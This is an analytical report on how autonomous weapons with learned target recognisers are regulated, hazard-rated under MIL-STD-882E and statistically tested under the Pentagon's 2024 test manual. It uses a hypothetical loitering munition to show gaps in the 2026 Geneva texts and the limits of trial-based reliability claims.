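Neither Australia nor Mexico named an opponent of "realistic". Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening other widely supported provisions, but that is not evidence that either objected to this word. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions whether the word was restored. Singapore preferred a formulation from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Mexico was willing to accept the ICRC's term "representativeness". "Representativeness"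 might have been the better choice, because testers can measure how closely the weather, targets and decoys in a trial match those expected in the field, while engineers can disagree indefinitely about whether a simulator looks real.

### Four words that came and went

The December version doesn't contain the words predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. They entered the draft during 2026, but the final text omits all four, according to Human Rights Watch. The final text is therefore no weaker on this point than the December version, but considerably weaker than the draft of early September. The change came quickly, since Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability on 3 September.

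By then, delegations were debating the right question. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Australia, France, Singapore and Britain wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". That would have eased the lawyers' concerns without setting a standard, because "sufficiently reliable" gives the Plover's makers no more guidance than the directive's "sufficient confidence" does. But a later technical annex could have attached an error limit to the word "reliable". Anyone drafting that annex now would have to argue for the requirement itself before discussing the limit.

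Britain also wanted to drop "traceable", which it considered close enough to "explainable", but the two seem to differ by the British delegate's own account. The delegate said traceability concerns the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic of its decisions. If a weapon dived on a tractor in January, an investigator with a record of these could discover that the training pictures stopped in October, which an explanation of why the classifier gave one picture a score of 0.93 might not reveal.

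The group also made a less conspicuous change to the sentence that introduces testing and training. Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. The chair thought this too difficult to guarantee, so on 3 September he changed the sentence to require only that these *can* be understood. He repeated that wording when he summarised the adopted text. His concern was reasonable, since no government can guarantee what a tired operator has understood. But an army could meet the new requirement by issuing an accurate manual, even if nobody read it, whereas the old wording would have given it a reason to test whether its crews understood the weapon.

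### Limits, shutdown and retraining

Like the directive, the December clause on limits mentions time and area, but it adds the number of engagements. The addition makes no difference to the Plover, which destroys itself in its only attack, but it matters for a gun or a drone boat that can fire again. Neither text sets a maximum for any of these limits.

Under the December wording, states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has an automatic means of destroying or neutralising itself. Because of "and/or", a Plover with a 30-minute timer and no abort key would comply, although nobody could stop it from attacking a tractor. An automatic rule alone makes sense for a weapon with no radio link, but "and" would have been safer for a weapon that has one. The text also does not define "timely". During the Plover's 15-second dive, an abort command that takes effect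 after 12 seconds might be timely over a field but too late over a village.

The clause beside it would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Türkiye recorded its understanding that a related clause in the late draft allowed autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits a person had already authorised.

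The clause on modifications is useful for learned components because it calls for a review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Retraining the Plover's classifier could have that effect, so the clause would apply to a change that the US retest rule, read narrowly, might not cover. But the review concerns only compliance with the law of war, and a lawyer can carry it out without repeat test flights unless the lawyer insists on new data.

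### No pass mark and no inspector

The December text sets no maximum error rate, required confidence level or minimum number of trials. It comes closest to a threshold with a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. One could argue that this forbids sending a summer-trained Plover out in snow, because its makers don't know how often it will mistake a tractor for a tank. The army could reply that its commander anticipated some mistakes and limited them with a 4 km box. The text gives no measure for deciding which argument is right.

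The text also provides no outside check. It encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily and requires them to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. No international body can ask for test results. Türkiye stated for the record that the final report should not be read as requiring a state to share source code or training data. Without the training data, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell whether a state has dealt with bias in it.

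The best defence of the text is that the group wasn't writing a treaty, as France and Portugal reminded it, and negotiators could add details later. But even without a common error limit, the group could have required each state to report whether its weapons met limits the state had set itself.

Other international commitments are no more demanding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not set a pass mark for the tests or create an inspectorate. The shutdown safeguard also depends on somebody noticing the unintended behaviour, which is difficult because a Plover that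 has confidently misidentified a tractor as a tank looks much like one diving at a real tank.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced their own documents. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 Blueprint for Action. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed its successor, Pathways to Action, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) describes the same aim for the third summit, held in La Coruña in February 2026.

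### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's elements went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

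Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States and Russia both preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment in the September text. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the *Washington Post* reported that the two countries forced out a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected.

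The conference again ended with delegates negotiating the wording late into the night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through closed meetings. Løvold works for a group that advocates a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him, so his account of motives calls for some caution. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

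The states agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028. An expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Any such treaty would again need consensus, so Russia or the United States could refuse it in 2028 as well.

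The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. To apply a ban on unpredictable weapons, states would need a way to establish, from a finite number of tests, that a weapon is predictable enough under stated conditions. The group will have to start work on that from a text that no longer contains the word "predictable".

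## MIL-STD-882E: hazard analysis and fault tolerance for a learned target recogniser

American weapons programmes use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, to get from a list of possible accidents to an official's signed acceptance of the remaining risk. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva text explains how to do this. The standard covers hazards of every kind, from toxic materials to software.

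The current edition is Change 1, dated 27 September 2023 (GlobalSpec, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) traces the change to a Pentagon action plan on civilian harm, which ordered an update that would bring features such as a pre-planned abort after launch into safety reviews. The wording changes that Hales lists define civilian harm and add it to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. They do not mention an abort or any similar feature, so somebody else still has to write that requirement. The other changes were minor, and the method is still that of 2012.

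The standard binds a manufacturer through its contract. If the contract names the standard but no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements apply. The government must name in the contract each of the more detailed analyses it wants.

### From a hazard to a signature

The Plover's makers would first write a plan for managing hazards, open a log that the government can also read, and list the hazards in it. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which means unintentional death, injury or damage. One entry might read "classifier labels a civilian vehicle as a tank while the Plover is hunting". The missing winter pictures are a cause of this hazard, and the death of a tractor driver would be the mishap.

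Next they rate the mishap's severity and probability. A mishap that could kill someone is Catastrophic, the highest of four severity categories. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, with a separate level for hazards that the design has eliminated. The standard recommends real data over verbal descriptions. An appendix suggests minimum probabilities of 1 in 10 for Frequent, 1 in 100 for Probable, 1 in 1,000 for Occasional and 1 in a million for Remote. A matrix then combines the two ratings. For a Catastrophic mishap, the risk is High if the probability is Occasional or above, Serious if it is Remote, and still Medium if it is Improbable.

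In the earlier summer example, more than a third of the "tanks" that the classifier passed were civilian vehicles. If the Plover is equally likely to dive on any vehicle the classifier passes, the probability rating is Frequent and the risk is High. To lower the risk to Serious, the makers would have to reduce attacks on civilian vehicles to fewer than one in 1,000 flights. At one in 2,000, an army that launched 10,000 Plovers should still expect about five such attacks, which fits the standard's description of a Remote mishap across a whole fleet as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur".

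The makers then choose and implement controls, and check both that each one exists and that it works. Few of the directive's rules separate those two checks as clearly. But the standard accepts "appropriate analysis" as well as tests, so a programme could validate a control without testing it.

Finally, an official must accept the remaining risk before anyone, including people at a test range, is exposed to it. The Pentagon's acquisition rules specify which official may accept which level. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the future users, of equivalent rank, must also agree. Like the directive, the standard sets no threshold, and any level of risk can be accepted. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so a Plover rated High could go to war if the required officials agreed. But the standard does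 require a recorded rating before the decision and a person who has to answer for it.

### Why an interlock ranks above an alert operator

The standard ranks controls by how effective they usually are. The best is to design out the hazard. For the Plover that would probably mean an unarmed scout, which would not meet an army's need to destroy tanks. The next best is a design change that makes the mishap rarer or less severe, such as removing the search mode or fitting a smaller warhead. Engineered features rank third and interrupt the accident as it develops. A typical one is an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless a set condition holds. The Plover's might keep the warhead disarmed outside the search box. Run-time monitors also belong at this level. Warnings rank fourth, for instance an alarm on the tablet when the weather is colder than any in the training pictures. Procedures,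 such as an order not to fly over snow, rank last, along with training and protective equipment.

The abort key is hard to classify because the key and its radio link are engineered hardware, but they do nothing until an operator notices the mistake and reacts. Suppose the operator is watching the right video in 90% of wrong dives, recognises the tractor in time in 80% of those, and then has a working link 90% of the time. The key then stops about 65% of wrong dives. A tired crew, a second Plover in the air or a jammer would lower that figure. An interlock doesn't depend on an operator's alertness, and testers can trigger it hundreds of times under the same conditions. The Department of Defense therefore rules that no amount of training or warning can make a hazard count as eliminated. It also advises programmes not to rely on procedures and training alone where a mishap could kill or permanently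 disable someone.

But an interlock helps only if its condition is related to the hazard. The box interlock can work perfectly while the Plover dives on a tractor inside the box. An interlock can also act only on what it can measure, and the classifier has already misidentified the tractor. For the snow problem, temperature is a decent substitute, since a thermometer could lock out the search mode in frost. No such simple measurement distinguishes a hay trailer from a tank in July, so the operator may be the best control available in that case, despite the low ranking.

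A programme can also move down the list by judging the better options infeasible, since it has to reduce risk only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E barely defines which mitigations suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing safety measures from ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. The paper covers electrical and electronic systems in general, so it is more useful for the Plover's wiring than for its classifier.

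### Rating software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E bases the amount of analysis and testing that software needs on the severity of the possible mishap and the degree of control the software has. It doesn't use an estimated failure rate because most software is written for one application, so there is no record to estimate from, as there is for a valve that resembles earlier valves. The table applies these criteria to Plover functions whose failure could contribute to a death.

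| Control category | Meaning | Possible Plover function | Work owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software acts, and nothing can reliably step in | Search mode, no usable abort | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | Search mode with a fast, independent veto | The same |
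| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | Confirm mode with additional checks | The same, without code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Software informs a decision, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A map of old tank sightings | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Software has no safety role | A counter for spare parts | None |

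The search mode belongs in category 1 or 2, depending on whether anything independent can stop a dive in time. Engineers could disagree about which applies, but the required work is the same for both.

The confirm mode is easier to underrate because an operator has to approve each target, which sounds like category 3. But that category also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and an operator who sees a picture already labelled "tank" is not very independent of the classifier. Without other checks, the confirm mode fits category 2 better, and its classifier would need the full analysis. The directive, by contrast, exempts a confirm-only Plover from senior review. The standard's approach is more sensible here because it is based on what the software can cause, but it only works if the programme's engineers don't choose category 3 because it requires less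 analysis.

Software with a demanding rating is not necessarily dangerous, and completing the required work does not prove it safe. If the makers skip any of the work required for a category 1 or 2 function that could kill, they must record a High risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal request to accept the risk. A non-mandatory appendix bases these ratings on a functional hazard analysis, which examines what could happen if each function fails or acts wrongly. The analysis is optional too, so the ratings could lack that basis if the contract does not name it.

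### Fault tolerance and shared causes

A fault-tolerant Plover has to stay safe when a part fails. The appendix suggests design features such as redundancy, independence, fault detection and separate processors, and leaves the designers to decide how to combine them.

Suppose the makers add a thermal camera with its own classifier, and let the Plover dive only if both classifiers identify a tank. The arming circuit could also require a real launch, a minimum distance from the crew, and a position inside the box. A separate small processor would check these conditions, so that a crash in the main computer could not arm the warhead. The box check could compare satellite navigation with an onboard inertial unit, which estimates position from the aircraft's own motion, and abort if they differed by more than 200 m. A separate clock would enforce the 30-minute limit.

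Degraded modes would cover partial failures. If the thermal camera failed, the Plover could drop from search mode to confirm mode, because it would have only one of its two checks left. If the radio link failed as well, it would enter its fail-safe state. Each of these rules will cause some missions to fail. Under the two-camera rule, for instance, if either classifier misses a tank, the tank will escape.

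The appendix also rates a software defect by counting the independent interlocks and human actions that remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. This count gives a human action the same weight as an interlock, although the order of preference in the main text ranks human procedures last. A programme could therefore move from Serious to Medium by adding a second person to watch the video.

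The count is also easy to inflate. On a drawing, the Plover's safeguards are a box rule, a clock, a distance check, a thermal camera and an operator. If the daylight classifier mistakes a tractor inside the box for a tank, the box rule, the clock and the distance check do nothing, because their conditions are all met. Only the thermal camera and the operator could catch the error, and they count as separate safeguards only if they don't make the same mistake as the classifier.

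That condition matters a great deal. Take two detectors that each miss 1 civilian vehicle in 100, meaning that they report it as a tank. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as snow on the vehicle. The shared cause defeats both detectors in 0.5% of cases. In the other 99.5%, each detector has to miss about 0.5% on its own to keep its total at 1%. The chance of a double miss is then

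0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005025, or about 1 in 199.

Out of 10,000 civilian vehicles, one detector alone would misidentify 100 as tanks, two detectors with independent errors would both misidentify 1, and two detectors that share half their errors would both misidentify about 50. With shared errors, adding the second detector halves the error rate instead of reducing it a hundredfold. A third detector with the same weakness would change almost nothing, because it would misidentify the same 0.5% of vehicles.

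The box from the earlier example held 300 civilian vehicles and 6 tanks. On average, one detector mistakes 3 of the civilian vehicles for tanks. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces this to 0.03 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.5 if they share half their errors. Both detectors would correctly identify about 5 of the tanks, so in the shared-error case just under a quarter of the vehicles identified as tanks would be civilian.

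Even the figure for independent detectors can give a misleading rating, because the rating depends on whether probability is counted per vehicle or per flight. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle is Remote, which makes the risk Serious. On a flight over 300 civilian vehicles, the chance that at least one passes the detectors is about 3%. If no real tanks are left in the box, the Plover would therefore attack a civilian vehicle on about 3% of flights, which would make the probability Probable and the risk High. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can at least see which count the makers used.

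Shared causes are not always obvious. The two Plover classifiers use different cameras, but the same company may have trained both on pictures from the same summer. A tractor's hot engine may make it look like a tank in thermal images, and its snow-covered outline may do so in daylight, for much the same reason. Both cameras may also draw power from one battery. Separate test scores would not reveal any of this, so testers have to run both classifiers on the same difficult scenes and count how often they fail together.

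### What code analysis cannot find

The software rules fit the box check well, because a reviewer reading its 30 or so lines of code may well notice that a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "less than". The same work reveals much less about the classifier. There is no complete requirement to analyse, the architecture and design documents describe layers of numbers, and the code mostly multiplies those numbers together. A classifier trained with winter pictures can run on exactly the same code as one trained without them, so the makers could complete every analysis in the table in good faith and never learn that snow is a problem.

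The standard defines software as instructions and data, so a model's trained weights arguably fall within it. But its reasoning suits written code. It favours reading the code over estimating failure rates because a new program has no history from which to estimate a rate. Testers can estimate a classifier's error rate in an afternoon by running it on 20,000 new pictures and counting the errors. That estimate is valid only for scenes like those in the pictures, so the data deserve as much analysis as the code. The required in-depth safety testing could include analysis of the data, but the standard doesn't explicitly require it.

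*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the January 2021 cover letter of a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F. The letter called MIL-STD-882E's guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" and explained that earlier software analysis had assumed deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. That explanation doesn't quite fit the Plover. Nobody can predict how its trained classifier will score a picture they have not tried, even though it may well give the same picture the same score every time.

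The draft was to include a criticality index for AI, comparable to the existing software rating, but the index was unfinished. Green, who was giving his personal views, also described 14 tasks that Bruce Nagy of the Navy's China Lake weapons centre had written for AI developers. The tasks cover requirements, algorithm design, code and testing, and each includes questions for judging an AI function's safety and reliability. Which tasks a programme must do depends on how much confidence it needs. The worked example is a pair of package-delivery robots with route planners, so it does not show how well the tasks would work for a weapon's target recogniser.

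Hazard analysis can handle bad data if analysts treat the data as a possible cause. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, does this for AI decision aids in air and missile defence. It includes a failure tree that connects training data with attacks on non-hostile targets. The project uses a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, but the Plover's makers could draw the same kind of tree under MIL-STD-882E, with "no pictures from November to April" as one branch.

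By October 2024 the Pentagon was teaching some of this. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online course for engineers that covers a criticality index for machine learning, evidence that AI tasks are complete, and the importance of data for safety. The course draws on the 2023 edition and on separate machine learning guidance, so an AI index of some kind evidently existed by then. A more advanced course was still being written. Training is a sensible start, since Green had listed safety engineers' poor understanding of machine learning as a problem, but it does not oblige manufacturers to do anything.

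Changing the standard has been slower. The working group responsible first looked for an outside replacement. According to Hales, it considered 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one in December 2022. Among other faults, the candidate had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group later counted 62 gaps in the existing standard. As of October 2024, the group had not decided whether to revise the standard or rely on outside ones. If it chose to revise, the Air Force would publish version F in increments and then plan a version G.

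In the meantime, a programme office can combine the standard with other guidance. Tradewind AI's checklist, for example, covers testing against natural disturbances, drifting data, poisoned data and human error. A reviewer who used it on the Plover would probably ask about snow. But the checklist sets no pass level, and neither it nor the 2012 text specifies how many errors a classifier may share with its backup. The test methods that the White House ordered in 2026 could at least help testers measure those shared errors.

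Retraining also complicates risk acceptance. Under MIL-STD-882E, the government records the system configuration that supported each risk acceptance, and an official must accept the risk again if a new hazard appears or a known one turns out to be worse. A retrained Plover classifier is a new configuration, but only testing can show whether its risk has risen. The appendix lists "100 percent regression testing" as an option, and the Plover's contract could require it for every new classifier.

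## The Pentagon's 2024 test manual: realistic trials and what their numbers can show

A hazard rating under MIL-STD-882E requires a probability, and for a learned component most of the evidence for that probability has to come from trials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out how American testers should plan and run trials of systems with AI components. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. The manual is thorough about what testers should consider, but it sets no success rate, confidence level or number of trials, so each programme has to choose its own.

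The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as the Plover's classifier did. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice for the earlier, developmental stage. It warns that AI components whose workings testers cannot inspect lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also warns that written requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, inconsistent or impossible to test.

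### From an operating envelope to a list of trials

Suppose the army wants a Plover that works all year. "All-weather" is too vague to test, so the army specifies an envelope of five kinds of terrain (open farmland, scrub, woodland edge, village and desert), four kinds of weather (clear, haze, rain and snow) and three enemy countermeasure conditions (none, inflatable decoys and radio jamming). Test planners call terrain, weather and countermeasures *factors*, and the options within each one *levels*. Five times four times three makes 60 combinations. If the army also wants night flights, that doubles to 120.

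The planners then have to define a trial and a success. A trial could be one search flight over a box that holds a tank and some civilian vehicles. The flight succeeds if the Plover dives on the tank, and fails if it dives on anything else or finds nothing. A careful plan would also count wrong dives separately from missed tanks, because a wrong dive can hurt civilians.

Flying every combination is expensive, so planners look for a smaller set that still reveals a lot. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends design of experiments, a branch of statistics used to choose such sets. (DOT&E, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is the name of both the Pentagon's test office and its head.) A well-chosen 20 of the 60 combinations would expose the Plover to every pairing of terrain with weather, terrain with countermeasure, and weather with countermeasure.

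Flying fewer combinations relies on the assumption that failures come from one condition or from two together, and not from all three at once. That is often reasonable for a radio or an engine, but it is riskier for a learned component, since the manual warns of "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions. A Plover might cope with decoys in snow and with decoys at a woodland edge, yet fail when all three occur together. If that combination is among the 40 that nobody flew, the Plover enters service with the fault undetected.

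Test plans must also account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. For the Plover, testers could fly a few flights in freezing fog, which is outside its envelope, to see whether it climbs away or dives at something.

### Pictures the developers never see

Testers can try the classifier on stored pictures before anyone flies. Under the manual, developers teach the network with a training set and tune it with a validation set. They share a test set with the testers so both sides can measure the finished network the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set to themselves. It must contain no pictures from the other sets and include both familiar examples and examples unlike the training data.

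This is probably the manual's most useful rule for the snow problem, because a network cannot pass by memorising pictures and the developers cannot tune it to the hidden set. But someone still has to think of including snow in that set. Testers must define criteria for adequate testing, and the manual suggests measuring how much the test set differs from the training set and how closely it matches the place where the system will operate. A test set from the same summer as the training pictures would do badly on both measures, but the manual does not set a minimum for either.

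Test plans must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, recall is the share of real tanks that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of vehicles it labels as tanks that really are tanks. In the earlier box of 6 tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, snow lowered accuracy by only about two points and left recall unchanged, but it reduced precision from 64% to 38%. A programme that reported only accuracy would hide the increase in tractors and other civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks.

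High scores on pictures do not guarantee successful dives. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that a module's technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025). The tracker may lose a tank that the classifier found, or the operator may abort a correct dive. Engineers may also compress the network to fit the Plover's small processor, which can change its outputs, and a second training run on the same 60,000 pictures can produce a different network. The manual requires testers to take both effects into account, so they should test the exact version that will fly, on the hardware that will run it.

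### Simulated flights and real ones

According to DOT&E's annual report, live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". The manual therefore calls for live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real crews using real equipment, real crews in simulators, and forces that exist only in software. Simulation is most valuable for testing rare and dangerous conditions and for pushing a system until it breaks.

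The F-35 fighter is one example, though it is a conventional piloted aircraft. DOT&E says the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment made an adequate operational test possible, because pilots could fly against dense enemy defences that no open-air range could reproduce. The office signed the test report in early 2024, after a programme of several years.

A simulator needs testing too. The Plover's testers might fly 40 live search flights and record the weather, positions, video and classifier scores. They would then recreate those flights in the simulator and compare the scores as well as the hits and misses, because scores carry far more information. If the real classifier gives a snow-covered tractor 0.93 and the simulated one gives it 0.60, the simulated snow is wrong, even if both the real and simulated flights hit the tank. A harder check is to use the simulator to predict the results of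 flights in a combination of conditions that nobody has flown yet, and then fly them.

This comparison is called validation. An official then accredits the simulator, accepting it for a stated use. Accreditation for flights over dry farmland should not carry over to flights over snowy villages, and it should not last indefinitely. DOT&E's report calls for simulations to undergo these checks "rigorously and continuously".

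### An opponent who learns, and a crew that gets tired

An enemy will use countermeasures beyond the three in the envelope. The manual requires live-fire tests to include attempts to poison the data, fool the network with deceptive inputs and extract information from it. The guidebook also lists adversarial testing among its methods. But opponents are dangerous because they adapt, and the manual does not require the attacker to adapt between runs.

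For the Plover, the testers could give a team of engineers two weeks, a field, some tarpaulins and paint, and the result of every flight. If the team needs nine days to find a pattern that makes a hay trailer look like a tank, the army learns the trick and how much time and money it took to find. This doesn't give the army a failure rate, but it does give a rough idea of how soon a real enemy would manage the same thing.

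Testers must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, how heavy their workload is, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The Plover's testers could arrange some dives at tractors without warning the operators, and count how many the operators abort. In the earlier example, crews aborted 34 of 40 such dives, or 85%. From that sample, the testers could claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above roughly 72%. Volunteers on a quiet range may also do better than soldiers who have not slept. According to DOT&E's report, surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration, so some of this evidence will always rest on self-reports.

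Trials are worth little without good records. The manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and track versions of the models and the data. Programmes must also prepare model cards and data cards, which are short documents on what a network can do and where its data came from. The guidebook adds "cognitive instrumentation", meaning equipment and software that record how an autonomous system perceived and judged a situation as well as how it acted. Without such a record, a tester who sees the Plover dive at a trailer cannot tell whether the classifier, the tracker or the jammer caused the error.

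### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Plover's true success rate is *p* and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or pⁿ. If *p* is 0.9, the chance of 28 straight successes is 5.2%, and the chance of 29 is 4.7%. A Plover that succeeds 90% of the time or less would therefore get through 29 flights without a failure less than once in 20 attempts. If it does get through, the testers can claim a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The general rule is

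n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

where *ln* is the natural logarithm.

| Success rate to show, at 95% confidence | Flights needed with no failure | Flights needed if one fails | Flawless flights needed for 60 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 1,740 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 17,940 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 179,700 |

The 95% means that a test of this kind would pass a substandard weapon at most one time in 20, not that this particular Plover has a 95% chance of being good enough.

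By this formula, June's forty successful aborts in forty attempts show only that aborts succeed at least 93% of the time. To show that the Plover stays below the one-in-1,000 line between High and Serious risk under MIL-STD-882E, its makers would need 2,995 flights without an attack on a civilian vehicle.

Testers fly 29 times in each combination because 29 flights in all would leave at least 31 of the 60 combinations untried. After 1,740 flawless flights, they could claim an average success rate of about 99.8% across all the combinations, but that average can hide a much lower rate in one of them. For decoys in snow at a woodland edge, they would still have only 29 flights and could claim only 90%.

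The flawless plan would also probably reject a good weapon. If the Plover has a true success rate of 99% in every combination, it has about a 75% chance of getting through 29 flights in any one of them, but only about a one in 40 million chance of getting through all 1,740. To have a 90% chance of passing the whole plan, it would need a true success rate of roughly 99.994%, even though the plan is meant to show only 90% per combination. Testers who want a fair test have to allow some failures, and each failure they allow requires more flights. With one failure in 46 allowed, the same Plover would pass in any one combination about 92% of the time, but the plan would grow to 2,760 flights and the Plover would still be very unlikely to pass in all 60 combinations.

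### What an enemy or an update does to the numbers

The formula assumes that the trials are drawn from real use, which an enemy can change at will. Suppose the Plover succeeds 99.9% of the time in ordinary conditions and 40% of the time against a new kind of netting. If one test flight in 100 includes the netting, the testers will find an average success rate of about 99.3%. Once the enemy learns that the netting works and hangs it over half the tanks, the rate drops to about 70%, although nothing about the Plover has changed. An update can also change how crews use the weapon. If the makers announce a winter version, units will fly it over snow, and the earlier flights over dry fields will no longer represent real use.

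The system must also stay the same throughout. Retraining breaks this assumption because the earlier flights tested a different network. A jammer can break it mid-flight by forcing the Plover into a degraded mode, such as navigating without satellites. The testers then need a separate count for that mode.

The assumption that flights are independent is the easiest to overlook. Thirty flights over six mornings, five each morning, with the same tank in the same light, provide far fewer than 30 separate pieces of evidence. A standard rough correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of flights per morning and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results from one morning are. If ρ is 0.5, the 30 flights count as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent flights. If all 10 succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 74%.

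All Plovers carry the same classifier, so an enemy who finds a way to fool it can use it against every Plover at once, and a bad update reaches the whole fleet just as quickly. A failure rate of 1% could therefore mean scattered mistakes, about one in every 100 flights, or a year without mistakes followed by a week in which hundreds of Plovers attack tractors.

### Testing again after an update

Repeating the full plan after every change is impractical, since monthly updates at 1,740 flights each would require nearly 21,000 flights a year. The manual requires test plans to state how often developers train the models and what retesting follows. The programme manager must also set criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding. These requirements go further than the directive's retest rule, which a programme could interpret as not covering a retrained classifier. However,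 the programme manager who sets the criteria is usually under pressure to deliver.

Testers must automate as much of the work as possible, which suits a classifier well. They can run the hidden pictures through every new version overnight, then fly live only in the combinations where scores have changed, plus a few others chosen at random in case a problem doesn't show up in the picture tests. The random choices should include old conditions as well as new ones, as the National Academies committee advised. Testers must also help detect drift in the incoming data promptly and make it possible to go back to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble.

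Repeated testing also raises the chance that an inadequate version passes by luck. Suppose the makers submit 20 retrained versions in turn, none of which quite reaches 90%, and the testers fly 29 new flights with each. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one does is around 60%. The testers would see 29 successful flights and might forget the 19 versions that failed. They should count every attempt and require more flights as the attempts add up.

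The hidden pictures also become a weaker test with repeated use, because each pass or fail gives the developers a hint about what the set contains. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time. This partly solves the problem, provided that testers also retire old pictures or report results on the new ones separately.

### Very high reliability and the limits of testing

The formula is enough to support an old argument in software engineering that testing alone can't show very high reliability. To show with 95% confidence that the Plover attacks a civilian vehicle on fewer than one flight in a million, the testers would need about three million flights without such an attack. At 40 flights a day, that would take more than 200 years. One such attack would force them to fly still more, and any change to the software along the way would weaken the evidence from earlier flights.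 Better management would not help, because an event that happens once in a million flights will almost never appear in the number of trials an army can run.

Testers can also draw on flights of earlier versions. If an earlier version flew 400 times without a failure and the new one differs only a little, they might count each old flight as half a new one. They would then need 99 new flights instead of 299 to show 99% reliability. This is sensible for an airframe or a written abort rule, but for a retrained classifier the factor of one half is a guess, and whoever makes it largely determines how many new flights are needed.

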